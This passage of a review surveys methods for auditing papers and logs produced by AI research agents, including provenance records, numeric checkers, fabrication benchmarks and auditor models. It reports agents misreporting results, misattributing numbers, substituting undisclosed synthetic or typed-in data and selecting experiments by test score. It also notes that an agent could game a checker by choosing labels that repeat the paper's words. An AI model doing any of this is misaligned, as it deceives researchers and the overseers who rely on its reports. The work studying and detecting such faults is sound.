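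Yin and colleagues described this design in August 2026 as a specification, and had not yet built or tested it. They suggest measuring whether reviewers find unsupported claims faster with it than with the best existing records, and they warn that reviewers may ignore a log that adds to their work. It is also unclear how finely to divide the work. If every scratch file gets an entry, the important entries become hard to find. If another model extracts the claims from the finished text, it may overlook one, and a search for unsupported claims will then miss it.

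### Who decided what at an X-ray facility

A laboratory may know exactly which measurement an instrument made but have no record of why. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, tried to recover the reasons for measurements made during three sessions at a synchrotron, a facility that produces intense X-rays. Over more than 50 hours, one scientist directed a team of agents that controlled the instrument, analyzed the data and chose where to measure next on samples made of tiny crystals.

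The system saved every message between the scientist and the agents and among the agents, but nobody logged the decisions separately. Afterward, Claude Opus 5.5 read the transcripts and listed each idea, decision, finding and correction. It then linked each decision to the ideas and evidence behind it, and to any resulting change in the code. A link counted only if the same model accepted it in at least two of three checks, each with a differently worded prompt.

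About half of the decisions (44–52%, depending on the session) drew on another participant's idea or evidence. The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text but made roughly a third of the decisions, so the amount of text would be a poor measure of responsibility. In most corrections (59–68%), more than one participant was involved in making, noticing or fixing the error.

The reconstruction is less reliable for a single decision. A human annotator checked a sample of the chains of events, accepting a chain only if every link and name was right, and confirmed 62–86% of them. Two OpenAI models confirmed 79–94%. Luthra and colleagues treat none of these raters as ground truth and rely on overall shares. Someone investigating who approved one harmful measurement would need better evidence, such as an approval that the control software logged at the time. Yin and colleagues' design includes entries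 for human instructions and approvals.

An error in the X-ray sessions shows why a record of settings is not enough. The scientist had asked for measurement points as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. But the scientist saw on a plot that the points still lay on a grid with 0.05 mm spacing, because the code was not applying the setting correctly. Without the measured positions, a record of the configuration would have misstated where the instrument took its measurements.

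### When the experiment cannot be run again

A checker can rerun the analysis of an X-ray image, but this does not repeat the exposure. The sample may have changed since then, or the measurement may have altered it. Physical experiments therefore need other evidence in place of re-runnable code.

The record first needs the instrument's original file, with the settings and time of the measurement, because an exported table may already contain processing choices. It also needs the calibration that applied on that day. In the X-ray sessions, the scientist gave the agents a nominal distance between sample and detector, but a measurement of silver behenate, a calibration material, showed that this distance was inaccurate. Without the calibration file, a checker might have repeated the analysis with the wrong distance and obtained the same wrong result.

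Sample identity connects the file to a physical object. If someone swaps the labels on two leaves before the agent photographs them, the results can describe the wrong plant even if every later step is correct. The record therefore has to track each leaf from the plant to the image, including any step in which someone moves or relabels it.

Controls help distinguish a real effect from a fault in the procedure. The plant researcher could photograph leaves from plants known to be healthy, along with a color card, at the start and end of each day. If the healthy leaves also looked diseased by evening, the lighting might be the cause. Reed and colleagues include drift and noise among the things an agent has to consider in experimental work, since they are often unknown until someone measures them.

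Finally, a laboratory can keep some of the material. A frozen piece of leaf would let another team test for the disease with a different method years later, if the sample has not deteriorated.

These records can also narrow down the cause of a dispute. The error in Ferreira da Silva and colleagues' example of the "novel" materials could have been a bad measurement, a misread X-ray pattern, an incomplete database or a poor definition of novelty. Yin and colleagues would link the claim to the sample, the synthesis protocol, the instrument file, the reference set and the rule for novelty, so that a later correction could identify which of them was at fault. Machine-readable laboratory records are older than language-model agents. Ding and colleagues note that the "Robot Scientist" systems that studied yeast genes in the 2000s logged their hypotheses and provenance in this form.

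### Who writes the log

An agent can misreport its work in a log as well as in a paper, as happened with Claude Fable 5's completion checker. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish the links in a record by origin: the software that runs the agent can generate a link automatically, a person or model can infer it later, or the agent can declare it. They consider the agent's declarations the weakest evidence.

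The usual remedy is to log automatically in the execution environment, the software in which the agent's commands run, so that the record does not depend on the agent writing things down. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV in this way. A small piece of code around each tool saves its inputs and outputs, and another around the language model saves each prompt and response with the model's name and settings.

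They demonstrated the design on a system for printing metal parts, in which a language model helps choose the printer's settings for each layer. Each decision informs the next, and a part can have thousands of layers, so an early mistake can spread. With the graph, an engineer can trace a bad layer back to the prompt, simulation scores and earlier decisions that led to it. The evaluation was preliminary, and the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development.

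Automatic logging also has gaps. It captures only the actions that pass through the instrumented tools, and an agent with permission to edit the log could change it. Running the logger under a separate account or on another machine prevents this. Logging can also slow down the main computation. To avoid this, the system in *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025) holds provenance messages in memory and sends them to a database in the background, but a crash could destroy messages that it has not yet sent.

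The environment can also accurately record a false result. If a script prints a hard-coded 0.87, the log will correctly show that output. Similarly, a saved transcript proves that the model wrote a certain reason for dropping seed 3, but Wang and colleagues observe that a stated reason may not reflect what produced the decision.

### Bad experiments, retired models and costs

A complete trace can document a bad experiment, such as a leaf study that trains and tests the program on the same leaves. Yin and colleagues acknowledge this limit but reply that the log lets people inspect the questionable choice. In the leaf study, someone would still have to check the list that divides the photographs into training and test sets.

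Companies also withdraw the language models they host, after which nobody can run the model, even if the record gives its exact name. If the model only wrote the leaf study's code, other people can still run that code. If the experiment used the model to diagnose leaves from photographs, they can reanalyze its saved answers but can't use the model to diagnose new ones. Researchers can avoid this problem by using an open-weight model and keeping a copy of its parameters, though such a model may perform worse.

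Another objection is the amount of storage these records need. Liu and colleagues think capturing an agent's process adds almost no overhead, which is plausible for prompts and commands because they are text, but less convincing for detector images or for copies of a trained program from every abandoned run. Yin and colleagues suggest saving identifiers and hashes for most files and detailed evidence only for selected claims. This reduces storage, but a hash of a discarded file is of little use to a checker who later needs its contents.

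Some records contain patient data, trade secrets or private messages, and publishing them could cause more harm than leaving a result unchecked. In Yin and colleagues' design, a laboratory can hide the contents of an entry but not the fact that the entry exists, so reviewers can tell private evidence from missing evidence. The laboratory could show the file to a trusted reviewer, who would check it against the published hash. But hashes do not hide short or predictable values. Anyone could hash every accuracy from 0.00 to 1.00 and find the match, so the laboratory would have to add a secret random string before hashing such a value. It would also have to pay people to decide what to hide and who may see it.

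## Matching reported numbers to recorded results

When an agent has saved its result files, a program can compare the numbers in the paper with the numbers in the files. Before agents wrote papers, psychology researchers often had an article but not its data, so they developed checks that test whether the numbers in an article are compatible with one another.

### Checks that need only the paper

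Psychology articles usually report a statistical test with a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) and a p-value. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. Researchers commonly call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The test statistic and degrees of freedom determine the p-value, so a program can recalculate it.

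Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, checked reported p-values in articles from eight journals with a program called statcheck. The program converts an article to plain text, finds test results in the standard format of the American Psychological Association, recalculates each p-value and compares it with the printed one. It also allows for rounding. For example, it accepts a printed "p < .05" for a test statistic of 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom. A value of exactly 2.0 gives a p-value of 0.055, but the printed 2.0 could have been rounded from any value between 1.95 and 2.05, and 2.05 gives 0.0498.

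Statcheck found readable test results in 16,695 articles. In 49.6% of them, at least one p-value was inconsistent, and in 12.9% an inconsistency changed whether a result was significant. The program can't identify which number is wrong. If an author types 1.203 instead of 12.03 for the test statistic, statcheck flags the result even though the p-value is correct. It also misses most results in tables. In a set of 49 articles, it read only 67.5% of the results that other researchers had extracted by hand. *The validity of the tool statcheck* reports a sensitivity of 85.3–100% and a specificity of 96–100%, depending on the settings.

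Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, use simpler arithmetic. If people answer a question with whole numbers, their mean answer has to be a whole number divided by the number of people. Suppose 52 people rate a story from 1 to 7 and the article reports a mean of 6.28:

1. Multiply the mean by the number of people: 6.28 × 52 = 326.56.
2. The total must be a whole number, so the nearest candidates are 326 and 327.
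3. Divide each by 52 and round: 326 gives 6.27, and 327 gives 6.29.

No set of answers gives 6.28, so either the mean or the sample size is wrong. Brown and Heathers could apply the test to 71 of 260 psychology articles, and 36 of the 71 appeared to contain at least one impossible value. For nine articles they obtained the data or an explanation from the researchers, and all nine had reporting errors. Many of the causes were mundane: in one case a spreadsheet formula selected the wrong cells, and in another the researchers had excluded some participants from the analysis but not from the reported count.

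The GRIM test has limited use for agent-written papers. In the leaf study, one run on 50 photographs could score 0.86 or 0.88 but not 0.87. With 100 or more photographs, every two-decimal value is possible. The test also can't rule out any two-decimal mean over five runs on 50 photographs, because the total is then out of 250.

Passing either check doesn't show where a number came from. An agent that invents 52 ratings and averages them will report a possible mean. An agent that reports the accuracy of seed 3 as the mean of five seeds will also report a possible number, because a real run produced it. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) points out that statcheck and GRIM were not designed for papers whose tables a language model can generate in full. Brown and Heathers describe one sign of invention, a test statistic that agrees exactly with an impossible mean, which suggests that someone calculated the statistic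 from the printed mean instead of the data. But an agent that invents data and analyzes it correctly will leave no such sign. A checker needs the files to find out which run produced a number.

### Searching for the value

The simplest check is to search the files for the reported number. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a research agent that checks its own drafts in a similar way. It builds a registry of measured values, including rounded versions and the results of permitted calculations, and compares every number in the draft's tables with the registry. If no registry value is within 1% of a number, the software replaces that number with dashes. This can remove an invented number, but a table could still present the accuracy of seed 3 as the mean of five seeds if the registry contains that value.

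In *ScientistOne* (2026), the writing model links every sentence that contains a number to a log line. A program then compares the number with that line and accepts differences of up to 5%. In 15 papers, 627 of 639 numbers passed, and most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as the 80 in "80GB GPU". A link to one line is more specific than a search of every file, but the model chooses the line, and the program compares only the values. The 5% tolerance can also hide a serious error. In the leaf study, the baseline's 0.84 is within 5% of the new method's 0.87, so a number linked to the wrong method's result would pass.

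### A checker that also compares labels

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a deterministic checker that compares the words around a reported number with the labels in the result files. It works on ordinary files, so the agent does not have to keep special records.

The checker reads the paper's LaTeX source, the text file that produces the PDF, and extracts every number with a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent. Alfaqeeh and colleagues evaluated only numbers with at least two significant digits, because shorter ones match too many unrelated values. The checker skips whole numbers, most of which are counts or years, so it could not catch the paper that reported ten seeds when the agent had run nine. It saves each extracted number with its context, which is the surrounding 160 characters or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption.

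Next, the checker indexes the files that programs wrote during the work, such as logs and results tables. It leaves out the paper, the code and the agent's notes, because a number typed there isn't evidence that an experiment produced it. Each number in the indexed files becomes an entry, with its label or log line, plus the file's name and location, as context. The checker sets aside entries from bulk data, such as tables with more than 200 rows, because a paper's summary figures rarely come from there.

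An entry matches if it rounds to the reported number at the paper's precision. For instance, 0.8662 matches 0.87 because the two differ by no more than 0.005. If the paper gives a percentage, the checker also compares it with 100 times the entry, so 0.0804 matches 8.04%.

The checker then scores how well the context of each matching entry fits the context in the paper:

score = S / √(C × U)

C is the number of different words in the paper's context, S is how many of them also appear in the entry's context, and U is the number of different words in the two contexts combined. Common words such as "the" do not count. Suppose the sentence around 0.87 has 16 such words and an entry has six, three of which ("new", "test" and "accuracy") are also in the sentence. The two contexts contain 19 different words, so the score is 3 / √(16 × 19), or 0.17. With only two shared words, the score would be 0.11,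 below the checker's minimum of 0.12. Including U lowers the scores of long, generic entries that share a few words with almost any sentence.

A high score can still be a coincidence, because a directory may hold hundreds of similar values with similar labels. The checker therefore repeats the matching and scoring with ten decoys, made by adding or subtracting 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units in the number's last decimal place. For 0.87, they include 0.77, 0.85, 0.89 and 0.97. It then calculates:

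p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the reported number) / 11

If none of the ten decoys scores at least as high as the reported number, p is 1/11, or about 0.09. If one does, p is 2/11, or about 0.18. The checker requires p to be at most 0.1, so the reported number has to outscore all ten decoys.

Each number receives one of three verdicts:

- Certified: an entry matches, its score is at least 0.12, and the number outscores every decoy.
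- Unattributed: an entry matches, but the number fails the score or decoy test.
- Untraced: no entry outside the bulk data matches.

One paper in the benchmark reports that an entropy rises to 0.8749 bits. Two entries match this value. The better match is 0.87487, labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits", with a score of 0.38. No decoy scores as high, so the checker certifies the number. Another paper reports 0.1000 for an encoder, a component that converts sensor readings into a more useful form. This value matches 24 entries, but the best match is a training setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker leaves the number unattributed. Human annotators agreed that the first number was traceable and the second came from the wrong source. But the second missed the threshold by only 0.01, so one more shared word could have changed the outcome.

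### Where the unsupported numbers came from

To test the checker, Alfaqeeh and colleagues hand-labeled 256 numbers from 18 submissions in the *Into the Unknown* benchmark. The annotators saw each number in its passage and the three best-matching entries, and they could open other files. They did not see the checker's verdicts.

Forty-five of the numbers were settings or extraction errors. Of the 211 reported results, 158 were traceable and 53 were not. Forty-seven of those 53 were misattributed, meaning that they appeared in the agent's files but belonged to something other than the reported result. The annotators found no support for the other six. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that the checker had certified, so the raw counts do not represent all the numbers in the papers. After weighting to correct for this, 81% of the numbers that were not traceable were misattributed.

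The misattributed numbers followed several patterns:

| What the agent confused | What the paper reported | What the files contained |
|---|---|---|
| Statistic | An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | The standard deviation of a different experiment |
| Model | A score of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The baseline's score |
| Average | The mean error over three seeds | The error for one seed |
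| Condition | An error of 0.144 for a control on raw input | The error for a different version of the model |
| Unrelated line | An overhead multiplier of 1.57 | A step that took 1.57 seconds |
| Setting | A result of 0.1000 | A training setting |

Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents give their results descriptive labels and insert them into the paper automatically instead of retyping them. They expect this to remove most of the misattribution they observed. Automatic insertion would prevent copying errors, but it would still insert the wrong score if the agent selected the baseline's entry for a sentence about its own method.

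The files also don't show why a number ended up in the wrong place. An agent could confuse two labels, or it could report its best seed as the mean because the result looks better. The files would contain the same entries in either case, so a high share of misattribution is not evidence that the errors were accidental.

### How well the checker works

A plain search for the value is almost useless for finding these errors. It accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also compared each part of the checker on all 211 reported results. For a test that did not rely on human labels, they changed reported numbers to values that were certainly wrong and counted how many each method accepted:

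| Method | Reported results accepted | Traceable results among them | Deliberately wrong values accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere | 208 | 158 | 87.4% |
| Context score, without decoys | 103 | 95 | 18.9% |
| Decoys, without a minimum score | 120 | 104 | 3.8% |
| Full checker | 85 | 78 | 1.3% |

The full checker certified 85 numbers, of which 78 (92%, 95% confidence interval 84–97%) were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had fixed the thresholds before labeling any numbers, so they could not have adjusted the thresholds to fit the labels. They also tested the checker on eight held-out submissions selected after development was complete, and 27 of the 29 numbers it certified there were traceable.

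Most of the protection against misattribution comes from the context score. Adding the decoys did not increase the share of certified numbers that were traceable, and 17 traceable numbers lost their certification. The decoys did greatly reduce the acceptance of values that no run had produced, which matters little in this sample because few numbers lacked a source. It would matter more for an agent that often invented results.

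The checker certified fewer reported numbers when Alfaqeeh and colleagues replaced the count of shared words with sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. Tuned to be as reliable as the original, this version certified 21 of 129 test numbers instead of 57. Embeddings are good at recognizing paraphrases, but in a result file the difference between a mean and a standard deviation may be a single abbreviation, such as "std".

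To be reliable, the checker certifies few numbers. Its coverage, the share of all reported results that it certifies, was 23% after weighting, so for a paper with 100 reported results, someone would still have to check about 77 in another way.

### Adding a language model

A language model can confirm many more traceable numbers than the checker can. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same instructions, passages and three best-matching entries that the annotators saw. They compared it with the checker on 129 reported results not used for tuning. The model recognized 91 of the 94 traceable numbers, while the checker certified 51.

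The model was worse than the checker at rejecting numbers from the wrong source. Across all 211 results, there were 53 unsupported numbers. The model accepted 19, all of which were misattributed, and the checker accepted seven.

The two methods worked best together. The checker alone certified 57 of the 129 numbers, of which 51 were traceable. Requiring the model to agree reduced the 57 to 52, removing five of the six errors and keeping all 51 traceable numbers. Six errors are too few to establish how often this requirement would remove errors elsewhere. The methods are also not independent, because the checker selects the entries given to the model.

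Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the checker certify the numbers it can, then using the model to sort the rest for human review. When the model called one of the remaining numbers traceable, it was right 80% of the time. That is useful for deciding what a person should look at first, but one in five of the numbers the model called traceable would still be unsupported.

### Why an uncertified number may be correct

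The checker did not certify 31 reported results in the held-out submissions, and annotators judged 19 of them traceable. After weighting, the traceable share was 57%, compared with 72% in the submissions used for development. A journal that treated every uncertified number as false would therefore be wrong more than half the time.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed. For 13, the checker had found the correct entry, but the match score was slightly too low, typically because the sentence reported several results and many of its words were about the others. For another 18, a different entry scored higher, often a log line or an entry with a generic label. For the remaining six, a decoy scored as high as the reported number. This could easily happen in the leaf study if the results for seeds 2 and 3 were 0.85 and 0.87 and had nearly identical labels,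 because the decoy 0.85 could then match as well as the reported number.

A number can also be correct without appearing in any file if, for example, it is a difference that the agent calculated while writing. When a paper reports an improvement of 4.2 percentage points, as in an example from Yin and colleagues, a person can check it by subtracting one recorded accuracy from the other.

Combining missing evidence with confirmed errors can make a system look much worse than the evidence shows. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared their own research system with three others. They calculated an "audit claim drift rate", which counts both claims that contradict the evidence and claims that nobody could verify. The rate was 88.9% for one competitor's claims about what it had implemented in a memory system. The auditors could not verify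 eight of those nine claims, but they confirmed no contradictions. The paper gives the two counts separately, and readers need both to interpret the rate.

The same caution applies to comparisons between agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran their checker on 99 submissions with 14,577 eligible numbers. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8–17% for each of the other seven agents. Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the highest integrity scores from the official auditor, yet the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. However, the agent's files contained 99% of the values it reported. When the researchers read 14 of its uncertified numbers, they found that some were traceable but appeared in crowded sentences, and that the agent had calculated others while writing. The agent may have reported its headline results correctly and documented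 the rest poorly, but 14 numbers are too few to tell.

### How far the results apply

Two members of the research team labeled the numbers, and one of them labeled most of the numbers alone. They agreed on 94% of the 48 held-out numbers that both labeled, after the first annotator had revised four labels that broke the written rules, each time to the label the second had already chosen. When the first annotator relabeled 20 earlier numbers, only 15 received the same label, and every change was toward "wrong source". The study may therefore slightly overstate how many numbers were traceable.

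The samples are also small. The held-out test contains 60 reported results, and the estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed is based on only 53 cases. All the samples come from one benchmark, which has computational problems, LaTeX papers and machine-readable result files. The checker would need changes to handle results in databases or binary files. Even within the benchmark, the checker failed on 33 of the 135 submissions, mostly because their files were too large or took too long to process.

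Invented results may be more common elsewhere. In a broader study, *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues had a coding agent check 6,978 claims, mostly reported results, in 144 AI-generated papers by reading the code and running it where necessary. The agent verified 50% of the claims, could not verify 28.8% and labeled 21.2% as fabrication. This label covers any mismatch between the paper and the code or its results, so it includes errors that Alfaqeeh and colleagues would call misattribution. But in roughly 520 cases (about 7.5% of all claims), the code had replaced part of the experiment with simulated or typed-in values. The share labeled as fabrication ranged from 0.4% to 53.6% across the sources of the papers, which included older systems and conference submissions that people had helped to write. The split between misattribution and invention in one benchmark is therefore a poor guide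 to other systems.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker would miss many of these substitutions, because it can certify an invented value that a script has saved under a suitable label. An agent with information about how the checker works could also choose labels that repeat the words in its paper. Chen and colleagues' coding agent is more likely to detect an invented value because it reads the script, but it misses errors too. In a trial on 30 papers, human experts confirmed 142 of the 144 fabrications it flagged. They confirmed 270 fabrications flagged by a different coding agent on the same papers.

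## Tests with faults whose location is known

Experts can check the faults that an auditor flags, as they did for Chen and colleagues' coding agent. Measuring the auditor's sensitivity also requires a list of the faults it missed, and nobody has one for ordinary papers. Researchers therefore build test records with known faults.

Researchers can plant a fault in a sound record. In the leaf study, a researcher could copy some of the test photographs into the training set and show an auditor both versions of the record. The altered version tests sensitivity, and the original tests for false positives. Researchers can also set a task on which honest work cannot score above a known limit, so a higher score means something went wrong. For programs, they can hold back some of the tests. A program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones counts as faulty, even if an auditor judges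 it sound.

### An invented task with a known limit

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) invented a task because language models may have seen well-known datasets, and their answers, during training. A program receives a row of colored shapes and must accept or reject it by a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red." The researchers gave this task to two systems that carry out whole studies, Agent Laboratory and version 2 of The AI Scientist, and looked for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, using test data in training, choosing flattering metrics, and selecting experiments by their test scores.

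In the test of benchmark choice, each system had to pick four of 20 datasets, listed in random order under random names. Each dataset came with the best earlier score, which was higher for easier datasets. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice. Because the order was random, this habit did not favor easy datasets. The AI Scientist favored easy datasets when it could see the earlier scores, taking 47.1% of its selections from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0% when it could not see them.

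For the second fault, Luo and colleagues reversed 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would then score about 80% or 70%, and a score well above that limit would suggest that it had used the test labels. One of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs exceeded the limit, by one percentage point. Five of The AI Scientist's 20 runs exceeded it, and three of those scored 100%. The systems had replaced the supplied data with a subset or with synthetic data, rather than training on the test data, and some of the papers did not disclose the replacement. Another Agent Laboratory run also used synthetic data but scored below the limit. Luo and colleagues found it by reading the code and logs.

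For the third fault, Luo and colleagues defined two versions of accuracy. One weights each row by the number of different shapes in it, and the other by the number of different colors. By mislabeling selected rows, they could lower either measure and see whether the systems reported only the higher one. They found no evidence that the systems did this. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, even when it was the lower of the two. The AI Scientist often reported both, but in many runs it substituted measures of its own.

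The fourth test produced the clearest evidence of a fault. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects and reversed the order of their test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. A sound selection step would have kept choosing that experiment, because the choice should depend on validation data and not on test data. But Agent Laboratory chose it in 43.5% of trials, down from 78.5% before the reversal, and The AI Scientist chose it in 31.5%, down from 82.0%. In 49% of trials, The AI Scientist chose the experiment with the worst training and validation results, which it had never done before the reversal. Because the selection step is part of the software, the same bias could affect every paper the system writes.

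### What logs and code add

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could find these faults. For each fault they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. The systems had produced few or no examples of some faults, including test data in training, so Luo and colleagues edited existing projects to create them. The auditor judged the projects once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code as well:

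| Fault | Sensitivity, paper alone | Sensitivity, with logs and code | False-positive rate, paper alone | False-positive rate, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Test data used in training | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misleading metrics | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| Overall | 47% | 78% | 44% | 30% |

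Overall accuracy rose from 51% with the papers alone to 74% when the auditor also had the files. Half of the projects had the fault, so guessing would have scored 50%, and the papers alone were almost no help. The files helped most with test data in training, which is visible in the code that divides the data. For selection by test score, they doubled the auditor's sensitivity but did not reduce its false alarms. The published prompt for that fault ends with a question about data leakage, apparently because of a copying error. If the auditor received the prompt in that form, its scores for this fault may be too low.

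The 74% may be optimistic in other respects. Each prompt described the fault to look for, whereas a journal would not know which fault a paper had. When Luo and colleagues planted leakage in the code, they also changed the logs to match, so the evidence was certain to be there. They report results only for logs and code together, so it is unclear how much each contributes. Even with every file, the auditor flagged 30% of the sound projects.

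Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison with 2026 models. *DiscoveryAgent* ran a related test on its own system, inserting errors into claims from its research and giving an auditor model the full record of the work. The auditor's F1 score, which combines the share of inserted errors it caught with the share of its flags that were right, was 96.5%. In a separate study, the proportion of human reviewers who reported findings that matched inserted errors was nine times as high with an audit agent's help as with only the paper and code. This suggests that people need help searching a record as well as access to it. However, the system organizes its records specifically for auditing, so an ordinary directory of files might give worse results.

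### What fixed code and a model each detect

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) compares auditor models with deterministic checks. Dong, an independent researcher, tested their own system, CrossAudit. It first runs deterministic checks, such as whether every number in a report matches the source cited for it. An auditor model then reads the same files and grades each problem it finds as blocking or advisory. If a deterministic check fails, CrossAudit blocks the work whatever the model concludes.

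For a study of reported results, Dong took 74 outputs of small scientific programs that had passed tests written by scientists. Dong turned each output into a short report with a results file and a log, then made a faulty copy of each set. In 49 of the copies, the report, results file and log disagreed. In the other 25, which Dong calls fabrications, all three contained the same wrong value, one the program would not have produced.

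The number-to-source check flagged all 49 inconsistent records, none of the 25 fabrications and none of the 74 sound originals. It missed the fabrications because it compares a record's files with one another, and in those records the files agreed. The auditor model flagged 23 of the 25 fabrications in four readings by working out what the program should have returned. In one case, it calculated 1 where the report gave 1,000. For two of the 23, the model's own calculation was wrong, so it flagged a real fabrication for the wrong reason. Its performance on the 49 inconsistent records is weak evidence of what it can detect alone, because its prompt included the results of the deterministic check.

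These programs were small enough for a model to work through without running them. It could not do that for a program that takes ten hours to train, so a checker would have to run the code. In Dong's study, re-execution caught 70 of the 74 faulty records and missed the other four because the differences were within its tolerance.

The auditor also flagged 12 of the 74 records labeled sound, apparently a false-positive rate of 16%. When Dong's team read the 12 objections, they found that eight were correct. Some of the reports misstated where a program's inputs came from, for example. The other four objections were wrong, which is about 5% of the 74 records. Someone has to read the flags on records labeled sound before counting them as false positives, because the people who built the test can mislabel records.

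A second study used 280 tables of physical measurements, each with 120 rows and a description of every column. Half of the tables were clean, and each of the others had one of seven faults. The deterministic check was a validator program that Dong wrote from the column descriptions before creating any of the test tables. It flagged 92 of the 140 faulty tables and no clean ones. The auditor model flagged 65 faulty tables and four clean ones. Together they flagged 112 faulty tables.

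The validator found all 80 tables with faults it was designed to catch: impossible negative values, duplicated rows, placeholder codes and rounded values. It often missed mixed units and swapped columns because the resulting values could still be within the permitted range. The model correctly explained 18 of the 28 such faults that the validator missed. In one table, it identified a unit error because three atoms whose radii differed by 135 picometers could not have an average radius of 1.6.

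But the model found none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows, which a few lines of code can detect. Neither method found any of the 20 tables in which some outcomes had been swapped between rows. Every value in these tables is plausible, and only the relationship between the columns is wrong. To find the fault, a checker would have to analyze many rows together or compare the table with the original measurements.

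The study is itself an agent-written record. Claude designed, ran and analyzed the experiments under Dong's direction, and no human rated any of the auditor's findings. GPT-6 Astra reviewed the reports and was also one of the auditors Dong compared. The ratings affect the number of planted faults counted as flagged for a sound reason, but not the total number flagged.

### The price of higher sensitivity

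Dong also measured sensitivity on faults that nobody had planted. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote two short Python programs for each of 540 problems. Dong kept the 110 programs that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones, and 150 that passed both. The faults in the failing programs are harder to detect than average because the visible tests had already removed the more obvious failures.

The usual auditor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, flagged 10.7% of the faulty programs in one reading. When one blocking finding in eight readings was enough to flag a program, sensitivity rose to 30.0% (95% confidence interval 20.0–40.7%), with a false-positive rate of 16.0%. The eighth reading still added about two percentage points of sensitivity, so more readings would probably have found more faults. Throughout, each additional percentage point of false positives came with about 1.7 more points of sensitivity.

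The auditor's instructions also affected its results. When Dong added one sentence telling the auditor to look for behavior the visible tests did not cover, sensitivity after eight readings rose to 60.9%, but the false-positive rate rose to 36.7%. In a separate study of scientific programs, the auditor first received a description of a whole research problem, although each program solved only one step. It flagged 87.7% of the faulty programs and 68.7% of the correct ones, sometimes because they did not solve the whole problem. When the description named the step, these rates fell to 72.8% and 36.0%.

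An auditor can also flag a faulty program without understanding the fault. Dong kept the full text of the findings from one reading of the 110 faulty Python programs. In that reading, the auditor flagged nine programs but described the actual failure in only five to seven of them.

The hidden tests also have weaknesses. Twenty readings by three auditor models missed 57 of the 110 faulty programs entirely. Two models later judged that the instructions for 44 of these programs did not settle which answer the hidden tests expected. For example, a problem might ask for the most common word in a text without mentioning ties. A program could return the first of two tied words while the hidden test expects the second. An auditor that accepts this program has arguably made no mistake, but its verdict still counts as a missed fault.

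### Auditors from the same vendor

To guard against favoritism, CrossAudit requires the auditor to come from a different vendor, or model developer, than the model that wrote the work. Dong compared GPT-5.6 Terra with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which comes from the same vendor as the model that wrote the Python programs. Both auditors read each program eight times:

| What counts as a flag | GPT-5.6 Terra, faulty programs | GPT-5.6 Terra, correct programs | Claude Sonnet 4.6, faulty programs | Claude Sonnet 4.6, correct programs |
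|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blocking finding | 30.0% | 16.0% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Any finding | 34.5% | 19.3% | 59.1% | 34.0% |

The auditor from the other vendor looks far better under the first rule, which Dong chose in advance and which counts only blocking findings. Sonnet, the same-vendor auditor, has the higher sensitivity under the second rule, which Dong tried afterward. Sonnet raised problems in more than half of the faulty programs but graded nearly all of those problems as advisory, so the first rule excluded them. It also raised more false alarms under the second rule, where both auditors flagged faulty programs about 1.7 to 1.8 times as often as correct ones.

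Dong's software also ran the two models differently. It used a setting for Sonnet that makes its answers nearly identical each time, so seven more readings raised Sonnet's sensitivity by only 3.0 percentage points, compared with 19.3 for GPT-5.6 Terra. Under the first rule, the gap between the models grew from 10.1 points after one reading to 26.4 after eight.

The comparison therefore can't show whether models favor work from their own vendor. A fair test would run both auditors with the same settings, compare them at the same false-positive rate and include programs written by models from both vendors. Until then, requiring an auditor from another vendor is a reasonable precaution, but Dong's results are not evidence that such an auditor finds more faults.

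### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

In another experiment, Dong planted faults in 92 correct Python programs. In eight readings, GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 90 of the altered programs and 11 of the 92 originals. It had flagged 33 of the 110 programs with natural faults. The planted faults may have been easier to notice, but the two groups also came from different problems, which could explain part of the gap.

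Studies of published papers also suggest that natural faults can be much harder to find. Dong cites SPOT, a 2025 benchmark of real errors in scientific manuscripts. None of the models tested, which are now old, found more than 21.1% of the errors.

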